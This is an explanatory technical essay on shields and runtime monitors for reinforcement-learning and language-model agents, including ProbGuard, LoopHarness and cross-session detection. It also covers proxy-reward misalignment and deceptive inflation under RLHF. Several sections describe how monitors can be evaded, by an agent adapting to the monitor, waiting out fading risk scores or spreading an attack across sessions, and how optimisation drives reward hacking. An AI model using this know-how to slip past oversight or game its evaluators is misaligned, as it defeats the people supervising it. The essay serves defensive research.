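UPPAAL COSHY also estimates the transitions by simulation, because no algorithm can determine them exactly for systems this general. It takes a regular pattern of points in each cell, nine per cell for the bouncing ball, and simulates each action from each point. The resulting model includes only the transitions that occurred in a simulation, so it is an under-approximation, while the theorem requires an over-approximation. More simulations make a gap less likely, and Brorholt and colleagues also test the finished shield. The 10,000 runs without a failure put the probability of failure at no more than 0.053 percent, with 99 percent confidence. But all of those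 runs used one trained strategy, so this guarantee depends on the policy. The builder has to repeat the test for each new agent, because another agent might spend its time in the cells where the simulations missed a transition.

The grid also covers only a limited range of states. A falling ball can move faster than the grid allows for, and UPPAAL COSHY puts all such states in one extra cell. By default, the tool reports an error if a simulation reaches this cell. The user can instead declare the cell safe or unsafe, or let the tool decide by sampling. Declaring it safe makes the shield more permissive but leaves it with no protection outside the grid.

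The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues behave similarly. If the tank does something the model rules out, such as going from half full to full in a second, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on. This is mathematically reasonable, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In practice, a builder should connect an alarm to that event, since it proves the model is wrong.

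Harm that is missing from the specification gets through even if the model is perfect. With the kitchen rule as the specification, a towel can burn while the agent stands next to it, and the proof remains valid. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives a related example from driving. Designers usually specify a shield in terms of states such as positions, so a car that stops just short of a wall has avoided the unsafe position even if the braking injures the passengers. Cano and colleagues therefore build shields that also limit speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes, but a designer still has to think of each limit in advance.

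### Guarantees about probabilities

Some risks never fall to zero. If the front door jams once in a few hundred trips, a worst-case shield has to forbid all trips while the stove is on. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove that, whatever the agent does within their shield, the probability of breaking the rule is at most p, a limit that the builder chooses. Their model gives each action a set of possible probability distributions over the next state, and the guarantee holds for the worst distributions in the sets.

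The shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure it can still allow. Suppose the builder sets the limit at 1 percent per evening, and each trip to the porch has a risk of at most 0.4 percent. After a successful first trip, the budget is about 0.6 percent, because a 0.4 percent chance of failure plus a 99.6 percent chance of continuing with a 0.6 percent budget comes to about 1 percent. After a second trip it is about 0.2 percent, so the shield blocks a third.

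The proof tracks the same budget. Its expected value starts at 1 percent and never rises from one step to the next, even under the worst distributions. A violation corresponds to a budget of 100 percent, so if violations had a probability above 1 percent, the expected budget would also have to be above 1 percent, which is impossible. This soundness theorem covers every policy that keeps to the allowed choices, including one that remembers the whole evening or acts partly at random.

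The shield reads only the abstract state, so the theorem also requires the abstraction map to be what Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a safety abstraction. Apart from a technical condition, this means that two concrete states may share an abstract state only if:

- the basic statements in the safety rule have the same truth values in both, and the same actions are available;
- each action has the same set of possible distributions over the next abstract state.

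The three kitchen predicates fail the second condition. The state is (1,0,0) both one minute and nine minutes into a trip, but staying out another minute is harmless in the first case and breaks the limit in the second. The builder can either split the state or give both moments the same wide set of distributions, from no risk to certain failure. The second option preserves the guarantee but makes the shield stricter. A door lock that the predicates leave out breaks the condition in the same way, but the builder may not know that anything needs repair.

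The theorem also applies when the transition probabilities aren't known in advance. The method runs each action in each abstract state many times in a simulator and calculates an interval for every transition probability. The builder chooses the confidence level at which all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals. When they do, the guarantee also holds for the real system.

In tests on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, these shields reached the required level of safety. Shields that used a single best estimate of each probability often fell short when there were few or moderately many samples. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. The drawback of the caution is that, with too few samples, the intervals can be so wide that the method produces no shield.

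Sampling alone also can't show that a transition is impossible. If it never occurs in 1,000 tries, a 95 percent interval of the type used here still allows a probability of up to 0.37 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the builder knows either which transitions exist or a minimum probability for every transition that does. Both assumptions would be hard to defend for rare accidents in a real kitchen.

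### Learning how the agent usually behaves

Many builders have neither a model nor a simulator that lets them try every action. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) builds a shield from experience alone. While the agent trains, the program learns an approximate model of the environment, merging situations that seem to behave alike, and regularly updates the shield. The shield blocks actions that previously led to undesired events, as well as actions that look similar. It allows other actions the agent has never tried, because otherwise the agent couldn't explore, so it can't prevent the first accident of a new kind. In the experiments, the shield considerably reduced the number of undesired events during training.

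ProbGuard, the monitor behind the kitchen example, goes further, since its model contains no actions. The builder takes the predicates from the safety rule, records runs of the agent and turns each run into a sequence of abstract states. A program then counts how often one state follows another. In Wang and Wei's illustration, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off has a 31/184 (16.85 percent) probability of turning it on at the next step.

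Raw counts would give a probability of zero to anything that happened not to occur in the recordings. ProbGuard therefore adds 1 to the count of every transition that is possible in principle:

P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of recorded moves out of i, and k_i is the number of states that can follow i. Transitions that the builder has ruled out, such as a car reaching its destination after a crash, keep a probability of zero.

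The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A standard program for analysing such chains calculates the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes. It can halt the agent, or add a warning to the agent's prompt and let it reconsider.

Wang and Wei tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

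| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 68 |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 60 |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 52 |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 26 |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 25 |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 29 |

Strict halting cuts the unsafe rate from 40.63 to 2.60 percent, but completion falls from 59.38 to 10.42 percent, so much of the improvement comes from the agent doing less. Re-prompting has a higher unsafe rate of 14.07 percent, but the agent completes more than four times as many tasks as it does under strict halting. Per completed task, re-prompting is nearly as safe.

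Halting also looks safer in a simulator than it would be in a house, because the test episode ends when the monitor stops the agent. In a real house, an agent that stops on the porch leaves the stove on, and the trace continues into (1,0,1). A builder who solves a safety game treats halting as another action and allows it only where it leads to safe states.

Some warnings come much earlier than others. Wang and Wei also ran ProbGuard on seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a violation. With θ at 0.3, which caused no false alarms on their safe runs, it gave a warning before every violation. In three scenarios involving the same rule about stopping at a red light, the warnings came 13.41, 6.22 and 0.01 seconds ahead, and the last is too late to be useful.

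ProbGuard also has a statistical guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the calculated probability of staying safe is close to the true value, for example within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The household and driving tests used fewer runs than that requires. The guarantee does not cover errors from a coarse abstraction, and more data cannot fix them. The chain gives (1,0,0) the same probability of staying safe whether the agent left one minute ago or nine. More runs make that figure a more accurate average over both moments, but it remains too low one minute after the agent leaves and too high after nine.

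### What happens when the agent changes

The probability of moving from one abstract state s to another, s′, combines the agent's choices with the environment's response:

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′. ProbGuard estimates only the total probability of moving from s to s′. If the agent starts to choose actions differently, that total can change even when nothing in the kitchen has changed.

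Suppose that the recordings contain 50 moments at which the agent is out of the kitchen with the stove on. After an update to its language model, the agent becomes more talkative and often stays to chat with the neighbour. The table shows what follows those 50 moments, with invented numbers:

| Next state | Recorded agent | Smoothed probability | Updated agent | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
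| Back in the kitchen | 40 | 41/53 | 10 | 11/53 |
| Still out | 10 | 11/53 | 30 | 31/53 |
| Past the time limit | 0 | 1/53 | 10 | 11/53 |

For simplicity, assume that once an agent gets back, it stays until the meal is ready. The recorded agent has a 1 in 42 chance of passing the limit before it gets back, so its probability of staying safe is 97.6 percent. The updated agent's probability of staying safe is 50 percent. A monitor that still uses the old chain calculates 97.6 percent for both, so with a threshold of 90 percent it doesn't intervene.

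Wang and Wei call ProbGuard policy-agnostic, meaning that the method works for any kind of agent, whether it runs on a language model, another neural network or hand-written rules. But the numbers it learns describe the agent in the recordings. ProbGuard doesn't update its chain during use, so those numbers may no longer fit if its warnings change the agent's behaviour. In the household tests, the warnings improved the agent's behaviour. An agent trying to stay out longer could instead respond by acting normally in the states that raise the alarm and unusually in the states that don't.

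New recordings solve the problem if the behaviour changes once and then settles, as it might after a model update. They help much less with an agent that adapts to the monitor, because each new chain gives the agent something new to adapt to.

The robust shields avoid this difficulty by sampling each action separately to estimate P(s′ | s, a), which leaves out the agent's choices. But under a coarse abstraction, even that probability can depend on the policy. Staying out one more minute from (1,0,0) hardly ever breaks the limit for an agent that normally turns back after three minutes, but usually does for one that normally waits for nine. The second condition on safety abstractions rules out this dependence. If a builder skips that condition and samples actions anyway, the guarantee holds only for agents that visit the concrete states in roughly the same proportions as in the samples.

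### Monitors that check rules

Several monitors for language-model agents use neither a safety game nor a learned forecast. In AgentSpec, developers write rules in a special-purpose language, and the monitor checks each agent action against them. ShieldAgent uses a Markov logic network, which attaches weights to logical rules, to estimate how relevant each rule is in context. Wang and Wei describe such monitors as largely reactive, meaning they detect a violation when it happens or is about to happen.

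A rule that blocks a particular action, such as deleting a file, works whatever the agent's policy is, provided the monitor reliably recognises and blocks every such request. In this respect a simple rule is closer to a shield than to ProbGuard. However, checking only the next action doesn't ensure that a safe action will still be available later. For example, if a rule forbids being out for ten minutes with the stove on, an agent that has been out for nine and a half minutes and is two minutes' walk away can't get back in time. The safety game is designed to rule out such dead ends.

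Wang and Wei report that ProbGuard used 12 percent fewer tokens (the units of text a language model processes) than AgentSpec and needs fewer hand-written rules. Their household results include no figures for AgentSpec, so it is unclear which of the two prevents more harm.

A builder can combine the designs, using a shield to enforce the few limits that must hold whatever the agent does and a learned monitor to give early warnings about the actions the shield still allows. The learned monitor may also restrict the agent further, as long as it always leaves at least one action that the shield allows. If the agent changes, the warnings may become useless, but the shield's guarantee remains. Where nobody can write a model that covers the real behaviour, a learned monitor may be the best option, but the builder should treat its probabilities as forecasts for one version of the agent and measure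 them again after every update.

### How much of the world a model can cover

The case for shields depends on how many dangers a builder can model, a question that is part of a wider dispute over whether mathematical proof can make advanced AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a framework for safety guarantees. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. As evidence that such bounds are possible, he gave a small example in which an automated method extracted the algorithm that a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

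Critics object that most of the world, unlike addition, doesn't have complete rules. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs work by deduction from fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of them. Even with the rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. In another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software-testing researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same point about biology, where a proof of safety would require knowledge far beyond current science. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the use of AI to write verified software, but denied that this could replace other work on AI safety.

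Supporters answer that the modest record of formal methods so far is a poor guide to their future, because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics. They have been right that this would reduce the work of writing proofs. It does less to answer Dickson's objection, since a faster prover still needs a correct description of the kitchen.

Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme in this field to feature in the dispute, has since changed course. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, launched it under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 framework. Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*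 (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped its plan to fund a specialised team for the machine-learning part of the programme because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills.

The new May 2026 version of the programme puts that money into tools for modelling and proof. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations. The programme still aims to move on to physical systems such as energy grids and medical devices. Ammann, who now directs it, also writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

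The two sides now agree more about what to build first, but they still disagree about how widely the method will apply. Software suits a shield well because people designed it and can often list what each operation does. A household agent is a mixed case. The time limit on the stove needs only a clock, a location and a reliable upper limit on how long the walk back takes, while a rule against burning anything would need a model of every object that might be near the burner.

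Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to rely mainly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding ways to help people check both. It also plans monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model while the system runs, so that operators know when the model no longer matches the real world.

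## Keeping track of history across steps and sessions

Adding predicates makes an abstraction finer at each moment, but it can still be coarse over time. For example, splitting the state "cooking with the agent out briefly" at seven and eight minutes lets a shield enforce the ten-minute limit on each trip. The shield still allows a series of short trips during which the pot boils dry, although every state along the way is harmless. The clock restarts each time the agent returns, so no predicate about the clock can record the total time away.

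### Running an automaton beside the abstract state

Engineers add memory with a monitor automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads each abstract state as it arrives and moves to its next state by a fixed rule. If the abstract state is s and the automaton is in state q, the monitor evaluates the pair (s, q). The pair is itself a more detailed abstract state, so shields and learned forecasts can use it without other changes.

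The simplest automaton is a flag. The rule "send no email after opening the payroll folder" needs one flag, which turns on when the agent opens the folder and stays on. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, presents BPFence, a monitor that runs inside the Linux kernel and can chain such flags. For example, if a program has read a private login key and then opened a remote connection, BPFence can stop it from launching another program. Each of these steps is routine alone. One flag at most doubles the number of states, from 8 to 16 in the kitchen example, but ten flags can multiply it by 1,024.

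Many safety rules have the form "whenever X happens, Y must follow within K steps". Wang and colleagues' ProbGuard turns such a rule into a countdown with K + 3 states: idle, wait(K) down to wait(0), and violation.

| Current state | Reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | X true and Y false | wait(K) |
| idle | anything else | idle |
| wait(i) | Y true | idle |
| wait(i), i above 0 | Y false | wait(i − 1) |
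| wait(0) | Y false | violation |
| violation | anything | violation |

In the kitchen, X is "the stove is on and the agent is out", and Y is "the agent is in the kitchen or the stove is off". With one reading a minute and K = 10, the automaton has 13 states. It replaces the predicate about elapsed time, leaving two predicates and therefore four abstract states. Pairing each abstract state with each automaton state gives 4 × 13 = 52 pairs, but only 18 can occur. Idle can occur with the three abstract states in which Y holds, each of the 11 waiting states only with "stove on, agent out", and violation with all four. Longer deadlines produce more pairs. ProbGuard's rule for pulling away at a green light has four predicates and a deadline of 100 steps, which gives up to 16 × 103 = 1,648 pairs, and a learned monitor needs recordings that cover them.

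The automaton also allows one more step than the rule does. With K = 2, a trigger at step 0 leads to wait(2), and two steps without Y lead to wait(0). Y is then overdue, but the automaton still returns to idle if Y occurs at step 3. This hardly matters in the driving tests, where a step lasts a tenth of a second, but in the kitchen a step lasts a minute. Starting the countdown at K − 1 removes the extra step.

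BPFence avoids the extra states by storing each deadline as a time of day, so a deadline of an hour takes no more memory than one of a second. However, its programs run only when an event occurs, so a separate process has to check for deadlines that expire without one. An expired deadline also leaves no action to block, so Galletta's compiler lets rules triggered by one raise an alert but rejects any that try to deny an action. A builder who wants to prevent the violation needs a shield that acts before the deadline expires.

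### Harm that accumulates

The countdown does not catch repeated trips, because each return to the kitchen resets it to idle. It tracks only the current absence, but the monitor needs to add up absences across trips.

One option is a sliding window. BPFence can flag N or more occurrences of an event within a set period, such as ten readings of "stove on, agent out" in the last half hour. Another is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which engineers have long used to detect faults and attacks in industrial control systems. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the update rule:

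S_(k+1) = max(0, S_k + r_k − δ)

Here r_k is the new evidence of trouble, and δ is an allowance that keeps the sum from growing in normal operation. Suppose each minute out with the stove on counts as 1, every other minute counts as 0, δ is 0.25, and the alarm sounds at 7.5. A single ten-minute absence sets off the alarm. A nine-minute trip brings the sum to 6.75, and ten seconds in the kitchen subtract only 0.04, so the alarm sounds about a minute into the second trip. The drawback of the allowance is that an agent that is away for a quarter of the time, in short trips, never sets off the alarm.

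*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compared CUSUM with a memoryless test, which judges each reading by itself, for one class of attacks that never raise an alarm. At false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 percent, the long-run limit on the error these attacks could cause was at least twice as high under the memoryless test.

The builder also has to decide whose history to keep. BPFence can keep a separate record for each running program. If one program starts another, the new one would normally begin with an empty record, so Galletta's compiler copies the parent's history to its children. It also deletes a program's record when the program ends, because Linux reuses identification numbers and an unrelated program could otherwise be assigned the old program's history.

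### Monitors that start afresh with every task

Wu and colleagues study agents that start from one goal and repeatedly find new tasks, carry them out and save notes for later. The safeguards on these agents typically have what the paper calls per-trajectory reset. At the start of each task, the safety state, such as the record of recent violations and the current permissions, returns to the same fixed values whatever happened before, but the agent's notes, files and task list remain. Harm can therefore build up in the parts of the system that persist while the monitor's record of it is erased.

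Repetition raises the risk even if nothing builds up. If a safeguard fails on each task with probability ε, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in N tasks is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

If a safeguard is 95 percent effective on each task (ε = 0.05) and failures are independent, the probability that it fails at least once in 14 tasks (N = 14) is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent.

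Independence is a strong assumption, though. A fixed rule that blocks a request once will block it on every retry. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, attacks on an agent with only per-task safeguards had succeeded in 2.9 percent of runs after 5 rounds, 6.2 percent after 10 and still 6.2 percent after 20. If the safeguards had failed independently in each round, at a constant rate matching the first figure, attacks would have succeeded in 5.7 percent of runs after 10 rounds and 11.1 percent after 20.

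The paper's main theorem does not require independence. It applies to a set of attack runs and a comparable set of harmless ones when everything the per-task monitor receives over all N tasks, including any saved notes that the agent recalls, has the same joint probability distribution in both sets. The monitor's detection rate then equals its false-alarm rate, so to catch 99 percent of the attacks it must raise a false alarm in 99 percent of the harmless runs. As with the separation condition, this is because inputs with the same distribution produce alarms with the same distribution, however capable the monitor is.

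Resetting the monitor doesn't guarantee that the theorem's assumption holds, because a monitor without memory can still receive history through the agent's recalled notes, which are part of its input. The assumption can also fail when each task looks normal by itself. Suppose one task is to heat oil and another is to wait outside for a courier. Both are common, but on harmless evenings they never coincide. A monitor that judges the tasks separately would miss the combination, but one that keeps a record of the first task can catch it. The theorem doesn't apply here because the joint distribution of the tasks differs between harmful and harmless evenings.

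Where the theorem applies, storing old transcripts doesn't help, because they too have the same distribution in attacks and in harmless runs. The monitor needs evidence from another source, such as a ledger of rejected requests or a check that nobody has altered the saved notes. If such a check is positive in every attack and in no harmless run, a monitor that uses it makes no mistakes on those runs, but it prevents harm only if it runs the check before the agent acts. The theorem is therefore more about missing information than about forgetting, and a builder should find out whether transcripts would have revealed the harm before paying to store them.

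Even transcripts that contain the evidence can be hard to use. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three views of 26 attacks and 14 harmless scenarios that resemble attacks. The benchmark has one version in which each attack is visible within a single session and another in which much of the evidence shows only across sessions.

| What the model receives | Caught, visible within a session | Caught, mostly across sessions | False alarms |
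|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 highest-ranked fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

Azarafrooz designed the second version to get past the monitor that judges sessions separately, which partly explains that monitor's decline. It is more surprising that the monitor given the full log did no better, even though every log fitted into the model's context window. The numbers are small and come from one family of models, and newer models may handle long logs better. But the results suggest that a monitor benefits more from a good selection of its history than from all of it.

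### Risk scores that fade and risk scores that stay

A monitor can carry a single risk score from task to task, which takes almost no storage. After each task, it sets the score to the larger of the new evidence and the old score multiplied by a factor γ. It blocks sensitive tasks while the score is at or above a threshold θ. If γ is below 1, old evidence gradually fades, so one odd moment doesn't block an agent from sensitive tasks forever.

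Fading also means that an attacker can simply wait. Suppose that some evidence raises the score to 0.8, with γ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5. After one quiet task the score is 0.56, and after two it is 0.39, so the monitor allows sensitive tasks again. For evidence of size ρ, at or above the threshold, the number of quiet tasks needed is

k = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the wait to 47 tasks, but for any fixed γ below 1 the wait stays the same however long the agent runs.

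LoopHarness, the defence that Wu and colleagues propose, sets γ to 1 for the rest of the run once a rule detects a definite breach, such as tampering with the saved notes. From then on the score can't fall, and waiting achieves nothing. The paper compared the three designs on 200 attack runs for each combination:

| Quiet tasks before the attack | Score resets every task | Score fades | Score stays |
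|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% succeed | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

The change from 0 to 97 percent comes exactly where the formula predicts. But in LoopHarness, evidence short of a definite breach still fades, so an attacker who leaves only weak signs can avoid detection by waiting. CUSUM has the same weakness because its allowance gradually erases old evidence.

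LoopHarness also counts irreversible actions that its rules reject or link to evidence of an attack. This count never goes down, and the agent has to stop when the count reaches a limit B. Let m be the most irreversible actions possible in one round, and let p be the lowest probability that a final review catches a round containing a violation that the rules miss. The expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is then at most B + m − 1 + m/p. With B = 3, m = 2 and p = 0.5, the bound is 8, however many rounds the agent runs. The B + m − 1 part relies only on rules and on every irreversible action passing through the gate. The m/p part depends on p, which nobody has established for attacks in general.

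In the main evaluation, Wu and colleagues used five kinds of attack whose signs are mostly in records outside the current task. The attacks succeeded in 88.4 to 97.6 percent of runs against the baselines and in 0.1 percent against LoopHarness, which still completed 96.9 percent of the clean target tasks. The difference is so large partly because each kind of attack breaks a rule that one component of LoopHarness is designed to enforce. Removing that component raised the success rate of the matching attack by 96 to 97.5 percentage points. The result is good evidence that the components work as designed, but it does not show how many unforeseen attacks they would stop.

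### The costs of a long memory

If a score never falls, a false alarm has a permanent effect. In a further test, an attacker tried only to trigger the lasting score, and the share of runs in which LoopHarness completed every task fell to zero. LoopHarness has no procedure for lifting the restriction. Wu and colleagues conclude that it needs one with verified authorisation and a limited scope, rather than letting the restriction expire over time. In the kitchen, a person who finds that the smoke came from burnt toast should be able to clear that one entry, but the agent should not. LoopHarness does limit unfair suspicion by leaving an action's impact and the reviewer's uncertainty out of the score, because an authorised deletion, for example, has a large effect but is no sign of an attack.

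Written records can preserve mistakes too. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries that carry relevant context from one ChatGPT conversation to later ones. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Any error in a summary can affect how the model treats the user later.

Flags and deadlines take little storage. BPFence uses fixed-size tables, but when its deadline table is full, it drops the least recently used entry, even if the obligation that entry tracks is still open. Transcripts are far larger. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic compresses them in two stages. A language model first reduces each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred. It then summarises hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into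 a report that cites examples for a human reviewer to check.

The method suits harm that exists only in aggregate. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and only the pattern over many requests distinguishes them. The summaries can also reveal harm that the system's instructions don't explicitly cover, as when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Human raters found 96 percent of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to judge harm. But a summary is also an abstraction, and the second stage can't recover a detail that the first stage drops. The reports lead to warnings and bans after the fact, so they don't replace a monitor that can stop an action.

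Loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to reduce, because the monitor has to keep information about people who have mostly done nothing wrong. OpenAI argued in August 2026 that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was that month requiring business customers of its most advanced models to accept 30 days of data retention, while OpenAI was testing a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic soon backed away from its requirement after customers objected. Anthropic planned to phase in an alternative from fall 2026 that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage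 they control.

If misuse takes a form that nobody anticipated, a narrow signal may miss it, and without stored transcripts investigators can't go back and look. Customer-held storage preserves the transcripts, but investigators may need the customer's cooperation to read them, even when the customer is the suspect.

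## Why optimisation leads an agent into the gap

An agent can end up in a monitor's blind spot without knowing that the monitor exists. Developers usually train agents to maximise a score, and no score includes everything that people care about. Training favours neglecting something outside the score if that frees time or effort for something that earns points.

### What the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this in a general model. The world has L attributes that a person cares about, such as how many errands get done and how closely someone watches the stove. The person's utility, U, rises with each attribute. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and under it, lowering one attribute makes room to raise another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

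Instead of U, the agent receives a proxy, a score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. It changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, which would make room to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have finished.

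In a two-attribute example with invented numbers, the stove is on for 100 minutes, which the agent divides between e minutes of errands and a minutes at the stove. The user values the evening at √e + 2√a, so each extra minute of either activity is worth less than the one before. The agent's score is √e, which counts only the errands.

| Minutes on errands | Minutes at the stove | Agent's score | Value to the user |
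|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 36 | 64 | 6.0 | 22.0 |
| 64 | 36 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

For the first 20 minutes of errands, the score and the user's value rise together, so early tests of the agent look good. After that, each extra minute of errands loses more value at the stove than it adds elsewhere. At 64 minutes, one more minute adds about 0.06 to the score and takes about 0.17 from the value of watching the stove. But the score is still rising, so training continues until the agent spends no time at the stove and the evening is worth half what it was at the start.

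Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always bad, since the attribute may matter little. Their main theorem gives the conditions for a serious loss. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set for every u.) This tends to hold when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to raise, the more of it there is. If the omitted attribute can also fall far enough, full optimisation brings utility down to any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the agent uses. In the table, the loss stops at 10 because the stove can't get less than zero minutes of attention, but the minimum is far lower if neglect can burn down the kitchen.

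The paper's example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimising a proxy built from any two of them eventually left total utility below its starting point.

The theorem assumes that all the attributes compete, but in a kitchen some don't. The predicates omit both the towel's colour and where the agent drops it. No agent gains by changing the colour, but an agent can gain by dropping the towel if hanging it up takes three seconds and training rewards speed. A builder with a long list of facts that the monitor can't represent can therefore start with those that take the agent time, effort or money to preserve.

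The better an agent optimises, the further it moves down the table. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. A score that worked well for one model may therefore fail for a more capable successor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard in practice because the agent would have to preserve many things that nobody has listed. The other is for a person to revise the proxy regularly, so that it always includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use. In the table, the score would count errands for the first 20 minutes and then also count time at the stove. Regular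 revision guarantees improvement only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and reduces omitted attributes no more than it needs to. Without that second restriction, an agent could cause a huge loss in an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

Adding terms to a score can also go wrong. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy attaches a small reward to an intermediate goal that matters only as a step towards the real one, and the best policy under that proxy is to stay at the intermediate goal. For example, a kitchen agent that earned points for each minute beside the stove might stay there and never serve dinner.

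### When a person guesses the missing facts

Human evaluators guess at what they can't see, and training can exploit their guesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for training language models, people choose the run they prefer from each pair. A program uses these choices to estimate each run's total reward, or return, and the agent learns to maximise it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when the evaluators see only part of each run.

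Let s be a trajectory, G(s) its true return and O(s) what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that s′ is what really happened. The observation return is the average true return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

O acts as an abstraction map. Two trajectories that look the same to the evaluator have the same observation return, even if one ended in a fire. A person rating evenings from the kitchen monitor's abstract trace would read (1,1,0) as careful cooking and imagine a burner with no towel on it.

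Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF, which assumes that evaluators see everything, learns G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, observations that are fully determined by the trajectory, and evaluators who choose the run with the higher expected return more reliably as the difference in expected return grows. The agent then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, when it should maximise J, the average of G.

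The evaluator can err in either direction on a given trajectory:

- the overestimation error is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s));
- the underestimation error is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower. A policy that overjustifies gives up real value so that the evaluator will see good work.

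Their theorem compares a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J with one that is optimal for J but not for J_obs. If observations are deterministic, the policy that maximises J_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the other. This follows from the definitions, because

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻.

The policy that maximises J_obs has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error must be larger. Either its overestimation error is higher, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions, so a policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without containing any representation of the evaluator.

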